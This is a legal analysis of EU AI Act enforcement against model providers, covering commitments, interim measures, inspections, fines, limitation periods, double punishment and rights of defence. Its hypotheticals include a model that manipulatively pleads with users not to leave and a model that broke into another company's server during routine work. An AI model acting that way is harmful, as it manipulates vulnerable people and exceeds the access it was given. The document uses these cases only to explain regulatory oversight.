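A provider can avoid a demand for measures by offering commitments in a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it adopts a decision that makes them binding and declares that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies settle investigations without a formal finding that they broke the rules. The provider avoids such a finding, and the Commission gets a remedy without years of litigation. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office does not want a confrontation.

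The Commission can make a provider's commitments binding under Article 93 only if they concern a model with systemic risk and involve measures that address such a risk. If a provider accused of ignoring copyright opt-outs promises to improve, the Commission cannot use Article 93 to make that promise binding.

It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider for breaking a commitment. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure the Commission "requested", but commitments are measures that the provider itself offered. The Commission can reopen the case and fine any breach of the Act that it then proves, but a provider that had broken only its commitment could reasonably argue that Article 101 does not allow a fine.

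### Which steps can the Commission skip?

Under the Act, the Commission must request information before it evaluates a model for compliance, and it must evaluate the model before it demands measures against a systemic risk. It must hold a structured dialogue before it makes commitments binding. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to respond.

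The Commission can pursue a fine without taking other steps first. For instance, if a complaint comes with solid proof that a provider never adopted a copyright policy, no dialogue, evaluation or prior demand to comply is needed. The Commission can also return to a milder step, such as accepting commitments after an evaluation has gone badly for the provider.

This flexibility partly answers Baldwin and Black's objection that a regulator that escalates one step at a time may act too late to prevent a catastrophe. But the compulsory evaluation is a weak point. The Commission must carry it out before requesting the moderate measures that a dangerous model is most likely to need, while recall, which is far more drastic, doesn't require one. A Commission in a hurry might therefore find it legally easier to restrict a model than to demand a better safeguard.

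### Opening, closing and reopening proceedings

The European Commission opens proceedings against a provider when it is considering a fine. It can request information, evaluate the model and demand measures without opening proceedings. Article 5 of the Commission's Implementing Regulation does not specify how much evidence the Commission needs to open them.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a decision. When the case began with a complaint from a downstream provider, the Commission must first let the complainant give its views. The Implementing Regulation guarantees complainants this opportunity at no other point, so a complainant whose complaint never led to proceedings has no guarantee of being heard.

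Under Article 6, the Commission may reopen a closed case if the measures it demanded have not worked, if the provider breaks its commitments, if the closing decision rested on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. These are examples, so other reasons may also suffice.

A model that looked safe when it could only write text may look less safe a year later, once customers have connected it to bank accounts and laboratory equipment. The provider can rely on the limitation period only once five years have passed since the breach ended. The five years start again with each request for information, request for access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

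### Can the Commission act before it has finished investigating?

Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures against a provider before opening proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also find that the evidence suggests an infringement at first sight (*prima facie*). It may then, for example, stop the provider from releasing a model.

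The AI Act does not spell out any power to impose interim measures, such as a temporary ban, on models. This is a problem because under the EU treaties an implementing act may settle the details of applying a law but may not add to the law or amend it. The Commission relied on Article 92(6) of the Act, which concerns arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which concerns arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. A temporary ban on a model is neither an arrangement for evaluating it nor a safeguard for its provider, and it is hard to describe as part of proceedings that the Commission has not yet opened. Neither the recitals of the Implementing Regulation nor its article on scope mentions interim measures.

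Lawmakers have explicitly granted the power to order provisional measures when they wanted to, as in the EU's 2003 competition regulation and the Digital Services Act. Article 79 of the AI Act also provides for provisional measures against AI systems. Parliament and the Council amended the Act on 8 July 2026 without adding any for models, and the Commission adopted Article 5(3) twelve days later.

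The Commission has two good replies. First, Article 93 already allows it to demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, without an evaluation or formal proceedings. On this view, Article 5(3) only regulates how the Commission uses that existing power in an emergency. Second, the Act applies a rule from EU market surveillance law that lets an authority act before hearing the company if the matter is urgent. That rule would make little sense if the Commission could not take urgent measures against model providers.

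The other reply comes from competition law, where the Court of Justice held in *Camera Care* (1980) that the Commission could order interim measures although the regulation then in force did not mention them. It reasoned that the power to end an infringement could otherwise become ineffective before the Commission could use it. However, the Court found the power to order interim measures in the law that the legislature had passed, and did not allow the Commission to create one through its own rules. The argument from necessity is also weaker here, because Article 93 already gives the Commission a way to stop the supply of a dangerous model.

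Article 5(3) is therefore probably legally sound as a procedure for urgent restrictions that Article 93 already allows, but open to challenge as an independent source of power. The Commission would risk such a challenge if it used Article 5(3) to impose a new safeguard without evaluating the model, since Article 93 requires an evaluation for that. Article 101 also does not list ignoring an interim measure among the grounds for a fine, and an implementing act cannot extend the list. The Commission would be wise to base any emergency order on Article 93 as well.

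### The second track, for AI systems

The AI Office has separate powers over AI systems built on their provider's own model, and over AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. The European Parliament and Council added most of these powers in July 2026, in Articles 75a to 75c. In several respects, the powers over these systems are stronger than those over models.

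| | Models (Articles 88 to 93) | AI systems (Articles 75 to 75c) |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal complaints** | From downstream providers | From anyone |
| **Requests for information** | Provider must answer | Company must answer a decision, but not a simple request |
| **Inspection of premises** | No express power | Yes, within the EU |
| **Order to keep documents** | No express power | Yes |
| **Binding commitments** | Only on systemic risk | On any relevant duty |
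| **Breach of commitments** | Case may reopen; fine uncertain | Fine, daily penalty or reopened case |
| **Daily penalties** | No clear power | Yes |

The AI Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it can start an investigation of an AI system, and it must notify the company. As with models, it can use its powers before it starts an investigation. National authorities can ask it to look into a system, and it must tell them within four months whether it will act.

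During an inspection, officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or files. If the company obstructs them, they can call on national authorities and, where appropriate, the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the planned measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the AI Office's decision is lawful.

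The power to enter premises applies only in the EU, which limits its value against companies that do most of their work elsewhere. A sales office in Paris may hold few records of how engineers in California designed a chatbot. The AI Office may also inspect remotely, and it can order a company to keep any documents and data the Office considers necessary for judging compliance. For a model, by contrast, it can demand records, but no provision expressly allows it to order a provider to preserve records it has not yet requested.

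If the AI Office finds a breach, it adopts a decision to that effect and may order the company to fix the breach by a set date. A company that does not comply can face a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Article 101 mentions such periodic penalties for model providers in its rules on setting the amount, but lists no grounds on which the Commission may impose them. The AI Office may also charge a non-compliant company the full cost of supervision and enforcement.

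Oddly, the AI Office can search the offices of a company whose chatbot fails to identify itself as a machine, but has no express power to search those of a company whose model might help someone build a weapon. This is probably because lawmakers could borrow product safety inspectors' existing powers for AI systems, while the rules on models were added to the Act late. The gap leaves the AI Office more dependent on providers' honesty where that is most dangerous.

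### One company on both tracks

A hypothetical Californian company with an office in Dublin develops a model with systemic risk and uses it to run an app in which people chat with artificial companions. Users report that the companions pressure lonely people into buying more time. According to the European Commission's summary, the Act prohibits AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. Harmful manipulation is also one of the systemic risks that a model's provider must assess and reduce. The company may therefore have broken one rule as the provider of the app and another as the provider of the model.

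Suppose a consumer group complains about an AI companion app. The AI Office starts an investigation, orders the company that runs the app to keep its chat records and design documents, and inspects its Dublin office. The inspection uncovers written instructions telling the companions to discourage users from leaving. The company offers to delete the instructions and let independent experts check the app every three months, and the AI Office makes these commitments binding. If the company breaks them, it faces a fine and daily penalties.

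Then a start-up in Lisbon complains that its language tutor, built on the same model, has begun to plead with pupils who want to end a lesson. The start-up never instructed it to. This suggests that the model itself learned the behaviour, in which case deleting the app's instructions will not solve the problem.

For this complaint, the AI Office cannot rely on its power to inspect AI systems. It sends the company an Article 91 request for its tests on manipulation, but the answers contain little information. After consulting the AI Board, it evaluates the model and finds the same tendency in a wide range of conversations. If this amounts to a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can demand that the company retrain the model or add safeguards. The company may instead offer to do so in a structured dialogue. Withdrawing the model would be a poor first choice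 because it would disable the tutor and every other product built on the model. A Portuguese authority supervises the tutor itself.

Suppose officials in Dublin had also copied a memo in which engineers discussed the model's tendency to plead with users. Under Article 75a, the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Act also covers the duties of model providers, so the AI Office could probably use the memo in the model case too. But when it inspects a company, it must tell the company the subject matter and purpose of the investigation. If its officials had used a complaint about the app as a pretext to search for evidence about the model, the company would have a good argument that the court should exclude what they found.

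## How large can a fine be, and what makes it proportionate?

The Commission may fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four kinds of conduct that can lead to a fine:

- breaching the Act's rules for model providers;
- ignoring a request for documents or information, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
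- failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, such as restricting a model;
- refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate.

The Commission can therefore fine a provider for obstructing an investigation, for example by hiding test results, even if its model turns out to comply with every rule. The ceiling is the same as for the breach the provider might be hiding. This is stricter than the rule for companies that mislead national authorities about AI systems. The amended Article 99, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, caps fines for misleading answers at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million and fines for most other breaches at 3% or €15 million, so a company may find it cheaper to lie than to admit a breach. Article 101 removes that incentive, although it leaves unclear whether fines for a breach and for concealing it would share one 3%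 ceiling.

The Commission must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In competition law, EU courts have not made this hard to show. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a company cannot escape a fine on the ground that its lawyers wrongly told it that its conduct was legal. A provider that knows it has no copyright policy is very unlikely to escape a fine by arguing that it misread the Act.

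Negligence is harder to judge in safety matters, because Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluations and the state of the art keeps changing. A provider was probably negligent if it skipped a test its competitors ran routinely, but probably not if it ran the best available tests and missed a capability nobody knew how to detect. Following the Code of Practice should be a good defence, though not a complete one if the provider had seen warning signs that the Code does not cover.

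### The ceiling for three providers

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |
| €1 billion | €30 million | €30 million | 3% |
| €5 million | €150,000 | €15 million | 300% |

The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum stays at €15 million however small the company is.

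Turnover means sales, not profit, so a provider that loses money every year can still face a fine of hundreds of millions of euros. If the "preceding" year is the one before the decision, as it is in competition law, the ceiling for a provider with a turnover of €1 billion that doubles its sales every year will rise from €30 million to €240 million in three years.

Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers" and does not mention corporate groups. The law firm Freshfields reads the cap as 3% of group turnover. This is the sensible reading, since a large company could otherwise lower its maximum fine by putting its models in a small subsidiary. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice took the same approach to fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But the GDPR bases its cap on the turnover of an "undertaking", which in EU competition law means a whole economic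 unit. Article 101 does not use that term, and a subsidiary facing a very large fine would certainly point this out.

Whether these fines deter a provider depends on how much it gains from a breach. If skipping safety tests saves €30 million, the maximum fine for the €1 billion provider only cancels out the gain, even if the Commission is certain to catch the breach. For the €40 billion provider, the maximum fine is 40 times the gain.

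### Small and open-source developers

Article 99 protects small and medium-sized enterprises by capping their fines at the percentage or the fixed amount, "whichever thereof is lower", instead of whichever is higher. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended this lower cap to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown that category, except for fines over prohibited AI practices.

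Neither rule applies to model providers. The first covers "each fine referred to in this Article", meaning Article 99, and the second covers only fines under two paragraphs of that Article. Article 101 has no equivalent rule, and the Digital Omnibus did not add one.

A start-up with a turnover of €5 million that has built both a model and a chatbot could face very different maximum fines for the two, even though the AI Office supervises both. If it fails to tell users that the chatbot is a machine, the maximum is €150,000, because the Article 99 rules apply to AI systems that the AI Office supervises. If it fails to publish a summary of the model's training data, the maximum is €15 million.

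One argument for the higher ceiling is that a small laboratory could release a very dangerous model, and a fine of €150,000 would not worry its investors. But this argument works well only for models with systemic risk, and the ceiling applies equally to a late training summary. Lawmakers may have overlooked the problem.

In practice, a small provider has to rely on the principle of proportionality, which Article 101 mentions. A €15 million fine for a missing summary would bankrupt the start-up over a breach it could fix in a few weeks, and a court would almost certainly strike the fine down. The outcome is less certain for a serious breach. The Court of Justice held in *SGL Carbon* (2006), a competition case, that the Commission need not lower a fine because a company is in financial difficulty.

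Open-source developers face the same ceiling. The law firm Houthoff's *AI Act* explains that their exemption from documentation duties does not cover the training summary or the copyright rules. They also have to answer requests for information. A developer with no revenue could in theory be fined up to €15 million, because the cap is the higher of that amount and 3% of turnover. The Commission is very unlikely to impose a fine anywhere near that size on a volunteer project, but such a project would be unwise to ignore the Commission's requests.

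### How the Commission sets the amount

The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider made in a structured dialogue or under a code of practice. Article 101 contains no formula for calculating the fine, whereas the Commission's guidelines for competition cases start from a share of the sales concerned and multiply it by the number of years the infringement lasted.

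Suppose the provider with a turnover of €1 billion publishes a training summary four months late because two departments each thought the other was responsible, and corrects the mistake after the Commission's first letter. The Commission may fine it but does not have to, and a warning would probably be enough. If the same company skips required safety tests on two models and tells the Commission that it ran them, a fine close to €30 million would be easy to defend. The breach is grave and lasted two years, and the false answer is a separate ground for a fine.

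Article 101 requires the Commission to consider Code commitments without specifying whether they should raise or lower a fine. In principle, the Commission could penalise a company more heavily for breaking a commitment it had signed. The Commission's 2025 guidelines are more reassuring for providers. The law firm Skadden (2025) notes that they treat adherence to the Code as a relevant factor in setting fines, and PYMNTS quotes them as allowing the Commission to take Code commitments into account "favourably". Presumably, this applies only if the provider has tried to keep its commitments.

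Signatories also received a grace period until 2 August 2026, when the power to fine began. According to the European Commission, the AI Office would treat signatories that did not implement every commitment immediately after signing as acting in good faith, and would not reproach them for violating the Act. Any provider is probably safe from fines for a breach that had ended by that date, because EU law does not allow penalties to apply retroactively, but a provider whose breach continued past it can be fined.

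Article 101 lists far fewer factors than Article 99, which also includes the company's size and market share, the number of people affected, the profit it made from the breach, its efforts to limit the harm, how far it cooperated, and whether it reported the breach itself. The Commission can consider all of these when it weighs gravity and proportionality under Article 101. But no provision guarantees a lower fine to a provider that reports its own mistake, which is a flaw in a system that relies so heavily on candour. The Commission could fix much of this by publishing guidelines that set out how much self-reporting reduces a fine.

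### Are there daily penalties for model providers?

A fine punishes a company for what it has already done, while a periodic penalty payment pressures it to act by charging it for each day of delay. Under Article 75c, part of the separate rules for AI systems, the AI Office can use these payments to make a company answer a compulsory request for information, submit to an inspection, correct a breach or keep a binding commitment.

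For each day, the limit is 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", based on the previous financial year. Read literally, this could mean 5% of a whole year's turnover for every day of delay, or €2 billion a day for the largest of the three companies. The only sensible reading is 5% of average daily turnover:

| Worldwide turnover | Average daily turnover | Maximum daily penalty |
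|---|---|---|
| €40 billion | €110 million | €5.5 million |
| €1 billion | €2.7 million | €137,000 |
| €5 million | €13,700 | €685 |

If daily penalties were charged at the maximum rate, a company of any size would owe 3% of its annual turnover after 219 days. Article 75c sets no limit on the total, so these penalties could eventually exceed the ordinary maximum fine.

It is doubtful whether the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. The paragraph of Article 101 that grants the power to punish mentions only fines. The paragraph on the Court's review also mentions only fines, while its counterpart in Article 75c covers periodic penalty payments too. There is also no daily limit on such payments for model providers. However, Article 101 mentions a "fine or periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors for setting the amount, and the Commission's Implementing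 Regulation refers to periodic penalty payments several times in its articles on time limits.

The references look like leftovers from a draft or from another law. They could not create a power to punish by implication, and an implementing act cannot add one. If a provider refuses access to its model, the Commission can fine it but probably cannot fine it for each day it refuses. The Commission could make a new request and impose a second fine if the provider refused again, but that would be slower, and a rich provider might choose to pay the fines in exchange for the delay.

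### How long does the Commission have?

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Any step it takes to investigate the conduct restarts this period, including requests for information and the other steps named in the Implementing Regulation. Even with restarts, the limit is ten years, plus any time the Commission's decision is before the Court.

For example, a provider releases a model on 1 March 2027 without a training summary and publishes the summary on 1 March 2028:

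| Date | Event | Deadline for a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | The breach ends | 1 March 2033 |
| 10 June 2030 | The Commission requests information | 10 June 2035 |
| 16 January 2034 | The Commission opens proceedings | 1 March 2038 |

The last step would have extended the deadline to January 2039, but the ten-year limit makes it earlier. If the Commission fines the provider in 2037 and the dispute spends two years in court, the deadline moves to 1 March 2040. The Commission could use the remaining time to adopt a new decision if the judges annulled the first one over a procedural mistake.

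Ten years is a long time in an industry where a model may be obsolete after one. By then, the engineers who made the decisions will have moved to other work, and the provider may struggle to explain why it considered a test sufficient. Providers therefore have good reason to keep their records long after they retire a model.

Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. Attempts to enforce payment restart this period, and any time the provider is given to pay suspends it. The rules for AI systems will probably be similar. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission's draft of 12 October 2026 lists six steps that restart the five years, again with a ten-year limit.

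### What the Court can do

The Court of Justice of the European Union has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the Commission's fines on model providers, which means it can cancel, reduce or increase them. In most other cases against the Commission, EU judges can only decide whether a decision is lawful, and annul it if it is not. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, hears challenges to fines first, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

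The judges' power to change the amount of a fine is the strongest check on disproportionate fines, because a provider can argue that the amount is too high without proving that the Commission broke the law in choosing it. The provider risks having the fine increased instead, although judges have rarely done this in competition cases, where they have the same power.

The judges have unlimited jurisdiction only over the fine. A Commission order to withdraw a model could easily cost the provider more than the fine, but the judges can only uphold or annul that order, not replace it with a milder one.

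### Can a provider be punished twice?

One mistake may break several laws. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fines total €5.2 billion: €1.2 billion under Article 101 (3%), €1.6 billion under the GDPR (4%) and €2.4 billion under the Digital Services Act (6%).

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence (*ne bis in idem*). This rule applies to administrative fines if they are severe and punitive enough to count as criminal in nature, as fines under Article 101 very probably are. It covers only earlier decisions made within the EU, so a penalty in California would not prevent a fine under Article 101.

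In the leading case, the Belgian postal company bpost changed its discounts for bulk mail in 2010. The postal regulator fined it €2.3 million for discrimination, and the competition authority later fined it €37.4 million for abusing its market power through the same discounts. A Belgian court annulled the first fine because the discounts were not discriminatory. bpost argued that this final acquittal ruled out the second fine.

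In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the prohibition on trying or punishing someone twice applies if one case has ended in a final decision on the merits and the other concerns identical facts. Similar facts are not enough, but the prohibition can apply even if the two laws protect different interests. Even then, a second penalty is allowed if clear rules make it possible to predict that both authorities may act and that they will coordinate. The authorities must also coordinate in practice, and their proceedings must be close together in time. The second authority must take the first penalty into account, and the total must match the seriousness of the offence. The court saw signs that the two Belgian decisions, 17 months apart, were close enough.

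On the same day, the Court decided *Nordzucker*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022) summarises. The German competition authority had fined the sugar producer Südzucker €195.5 million in a decision that mentioned a telephone call about the Austrian market. The Court held that mentioning conduct in one decision does not by itself protect a company from a later fine for it, so Austria could still punish Südzucker for the effects in Austria unless the German decision had already been based on those effects.

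Suppose a provider trains a model on private messages without a legal basis and leaves them out of its published training summary. A data protection authority can fine it for using the messages, and the Commission can fine it for the incomplete summary. These are different acts, so the rule against double punishment probably does not apply.

The *bpost* conditions are more likely to matter if a social network builds its own model into its service and never examines whether the model manipulates users. The Commission could treat this as a failure to assess risks under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. If the facts were identical, a second fine would have to meet those conditions. Coordination should be easier than in the Belgian case, because the Commission enforces both laws. Coordinating with a national data protection authority would be harder.

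The Digital Omnibus partly addresses this in its explanatory recitals, which call on the authorities that supervise AI systems and platforms to coordinate, and to take into account earlier final fines for the same conduct so that the total remains proportionate. But the recitals let the authorities use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A company could therefore refuse and later complain that the authorities had failed to coordinate, though a court would probably have little sympathy.

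## What can a provider see and say before it is fined?

Before the European Commission fines a model provider, it must set out its case, let the provider see the evidence and consider the provider's reply. The AI Act contains little detail on how it must do this. Most of the detail is in the Commission's Implementing Regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Where neither law settles a point, the answer usually comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and decades of competition cases. No model provider is known to have reached this stage. In late November 2026, Uuk reported that the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information.

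### The rights in Article 94

Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives model providers the rights that companies have under Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, a 2019 law on checking products such as toys and machinery. These rights apply "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary adjustments, in addition to any more specific rights in the AI Act.

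Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, decision or order. It must send the decision to the company without delay and explain how and by when the company can challenge it. Before acting, it must give the company at least 10 working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review what it did.

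Lawmakers wrote Article 18 for national inspectors, so it is not always clear which of the Commission's steps it covers. A demand to withdraw a model surely counts as a measure. The Commission needs a formal decision to get access to a model, so a provider has a good argument that it should be heard before that decision too. An ordinary request for information probably does not count, since the Commission could hardly hold a hearing before every request.

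The more detailed rights in the Implementing Regulation apply only when the Commission is considering a fine. If the Commission wants a model withdrawn instead, the provider can rely on the 10 working days in Article 18, but neither law expressly gives it access to the file. Withdrawal should come with the stronger rights, because withdrawing its main model could cost a provider far more than a fine.

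The Charter partly closes this gap because it gives everyone the right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure against them, and the right to see their own file. A court would probably expect the Commission to show a provider the main evidence before ordering it to withdraw a model, unless the danger was immediate. The Commission could avoid disputes over this by sending preliminary findings in these cases too.

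### The accusation and the reply

Preliminary findings are the Commission's written case against the provider. Neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation specifies what they must contain. In competition cases, the equivalent document must set out the essential facts, the evidence and the legal reasoning, and the Commission may base its decision only on objections that the company has had a chance to answer. The Digital Services Act contains the same restriction. The AI Act's rules on models do not, but it follows from the right to be heard. If the Commission's findings are only that a provider reported an incident late, it cannot fine the provider for poor cybersecurity without first sending it new findings.

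The provider may reply in writing and submit evidence. The Commission sets a deadline of at least 21 days and may ignore anything that arrives later. As with requests for information, it can grant an extension but must consider whether the delay would harm the case.

The reply may be no longer than 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or about 35,000 words. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The reply must be in an official EU language, and supporting documents in any other language must come with a translation into one. An American company with records in English has nothing to translate, but a Chinese developer may have to translate a large number of test records in three weeks.

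The reply must also be correct, complete and not misleading. The Commission probably cannot impose a separate fine for a misleading reply, because Article 101 penalises misleading answers to requests for information, and preliminary findings are not such a request. However, a provider caught lying in its reply would reduce its chances of a lower fine.

### Who may read the file?

The Commission opens its file only if the provider asks, and only after it has sent the preliminary findings. What the provider then sees depends on who is reading:

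| | Documents cited in the preliminary findings | Other documents on the file |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider's own staff** | Yes, with secrets redacted | Normally no |
| **Named outside advisers** | Yes, unredacted | Yes, unredacted |

The outside advisers may be lawyers, economists or technical experts. The provider must give the Commission their names in advance. They cannot be the provider's employees, so its in-house lawyers see no more than its managers do.

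The Commission sets out in a decision, the "terms of disclosure", how the advisers get access and for how long. They may read the documents electronically or, if the Commission prefers, on its premises. They may not reveal the contents to anyone who has not signed the terms, including their own client. They may use the documents only in that case or in related proceedings under the AI Act.

An adviser who goes to work for the provider or one of its competitors during the investigation, or within three years after it ends, must promptly inform the Commission. The adviser must also give an assurance that they no longer have access to the confidential documents. The rule does not ban the adviser from taking the job, and the duty of secrecy continues after the three years.

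Lawyers are familiar with these conditions. The conditions may deter technical experts more, because few people can judge the tests of an advanced model, and many of them move between AI companies. A provider could struggle to find someone who is qualified, independent and willing to report job changes for years.

In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold or redact a document even from the provider's advisers, if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs the document's importance to the defence. To avoid disproportionate delay or paperwork, the Commission may also give the provider redacted versions of some or all of the file instead of giving the advisers unredacted access. The provider's own staff would then see more documents, but nobody on its side would see the secrets in them.

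The right of access also excludes internal documents and correspondence of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel and national authorities. A provider might therefore never see the panel's alert that started its case. The wording could also be read to let the Commission withhold its letters to a complainant, although a court would be unlikely to accept that. The Commission may still disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach.

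If the advisers think the provider itself needs to see a document, they can ask for a redacted version within one week of getting access. They can also ask for more outside advisers to be given access. The Commission may agree only exceptionally, when the additional access is indispensable to the defence. It first asks the company that supplied the document to consent, and if that company refuses, the Commission sets the terms itself.

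A week is very short for a file that may contain thousands of documents. The problem gets worse if the Commission counts the 21 days from the preliminary findings, as the Implementing Regulation allows, rather than from access to the file. Suppose it sends the findings on 1 March 2027 and sets the shortest possible deadline, so the reply is due on 22 March. If the advisers first see the file on 11 March, they have until about 19 March to ask for a document. Even if the Commission agrees the same day, the provider's engineers will have only a weekend to study it. The Commission should start the period for replying only once the provider has had access to the main documents, as normally happens in competition cases.

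### An example with a rival and a customer

Suppose the Commission accuses a provider of negligently skipping a test of whether its model can break into computer networks. Its evidence consists of a memo from a rival, describing how the rival runs such a test on every model it releases, and emails from a business customer, which had warned the provider that the model had broken into another company's server while doing routine work.

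The provider's managers receive redacted copies of both. They can see that the rival has run the test since 2025, but not how it works, what it costs or what the results were. The Commission has also removed the customer's name from the emails, but this achieves little because the provider already has the originals.

The provider's outside expert reads the whole memo and finds that the rival's test missed six out of ten known weaknesses. This helps the defence, because skipping an unreliable test looks less negligent. The lawyers can presumably raise this in a confidential annex for the Commission, but they cannot discuss it with their client. Only the client's engineers know how well the test would have worked on their model, so the lawyers ask the Commission to release the page with this result to the provider.

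If the Commission finds the request justified, it asks the rival to accept a redacted version, perhaps one reduced to the statement that the test missed "more than half" of the weaknesses. The rival could instead let another named specialist read the page. If the rival refuses both, the Commission decides. If the Commission decides to reveal the rival's secrets, the rival can challenge that decision in court immediately, as the Court of Justice held in *AKZO Chemie* (1986). The provider, however, normally cannot challenge a refusal to show it a document until it has been fined.

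Under *Aalborg Portland* (2004), if the Commission withheld a document that would have helped a company, the company only has to show that the document could have been useful to its defence. If the Commission relied on a document it had not disclosed, the company must show that the outcome would have been different without that document.

The customer has more to worry about than the rival. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the non-profit Future of Life Institute warned that a provider could punish a complaining customer with worse access to the model, higher prices or termination of the service. It wanted complainants' identities kept confidential unless the Commission gave reasons for disclosing them. The final text contains no such rule, although the Commission can treat a name as "other confidential information".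 The Court of Justice accepted in *BPB Industries* (1995) that the Commission may withhold letters written by customers who risk retaliation by a dominant supplier. That helps a customer who wrote only to the Commission, but not the customer in this example.

### What did the consultation change?

The Commission published a draft of these rules on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The most detailed objections to the procedure are in CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), from a trade association of computer, communications and internet companies. The table sets its main requests beside the draft, as PPC Land (2026) and the association described it, and the final rules:

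| | Draft | Request | Final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to reply** | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| **Length of reply** | 50 pages | More pages if the provider gives good reasons | 50 pages |
| **Advisers' access to the file** | Unredacted, on set terms | Only what they need to know | Unredacted, on set terms |
| **Time to object to disclosure of a secret** | One week | Extensions for large or complex sets of documents | One week |
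| **Reopening a closed case** | "At any time" | Only on significant new evidence | Phrase deleted, but grounds still open-ended |
| **Interim measures** | Allowed | Remove, or add a right to be heard | Allowed |

The Commission says it keeps the time for a written reply short to reconcile efficient proceedings with the right to be heard. That does not explain why the limit is 21 days. The draft allowed 14 days, matching the minimum in the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest digital platforms. Competition law guarantees four weeks, and the Commission normally allows about two months.

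CCIA Europe has the better argument, because a few extra weeks would hardly slow these cases down. Apple received preliminary findings under the Digital Markets Act in June 2024 and a €500 million fine in April 2025. If a case takes ten months after the findings, the Commission has time to give the company more than three weeks. The exception is a model causing harm in the meantime, but a fine would not stop that harm quickly. The Commission can still solve the problem by setting longer deadlines.

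The page limit is less of a burden. Fifty pages is also the General Court's usual limit for an application, and annexes give a provider room for its technical evidence. But the court allows longer documents in complex cases, and the Commission's own preliminary findings have no limit. If those findings ran to 300 pages on four models, a provider could reasonably complain that it had too little room to answer. A power to waive the limit would have placed little burden on the Commission.

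CCIA Europe wanted stronger rights of defence but also less access to unredacted documents, which would make it harder for an accused company to find evidence in its favour. Its members could be the accused in one case and the source of the documents in the next. Advisers also cannot easily show that they need a document before they have read it. The Commission was right to keep the broader access, provided it enforces the terms of disclosure.

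The Digital Markets Act rules use the same model. Under a recital published on EUR-Lex, the accused company receives redacted versions of the cited documents, and the rest of the file can be accessed unredacted on terms set by the Commission. In an ordinary competition case, the company itself can read redacted versions of nearly the whole file, but preparing them can take months of negotiation with everyone who supplied the documents. The newer model is faster, and probably fairer to companies with good outside advisers than to those that cannot afford them.

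The one-week limit for objecting to disclosure is a problem for a company that has to check hundreds of documents. It cannot be extended, because the Implementing Regulation allows extensions only of time limits that the Commission sets, and this one is set in the Regulation itself. Only "the provider concerned" can ask for an extension, so a rival or customer who supplied documents may have no right to more time under any deadline. But an objection does not need to be long, and if the Commission rejects it, the company has at least another week to go to court before the disclosure.

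CCIA Europe complained that the draft gave the provider no right to be heard on interim measures. The final text did not add one. Article 94 already gives providers that right, and an implementing act cannot take it away, but it would have been simpler to state it in the final text.

AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that a provider could not contest the terms of access to its model before it had to comply. According to PPC Land, the association relied on the Charter's right to an effective remedy. A provider can in fact challenge the access decision in court and ask a judge to suspend it, but the deadline for access could expire before the judge rules. A short hearing under Article 94 would resolve many disputes at less expense than going to court.

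The Future of Life Institute also asked the Commission to let outside groups and researchers submit evidence during proceedings, as interested third parties can in competition cases. The final rules contain no formal procedure for this. A researcher can still write to the Commission, but the Commission has no duty to reply.

### No oral hearing and no referee

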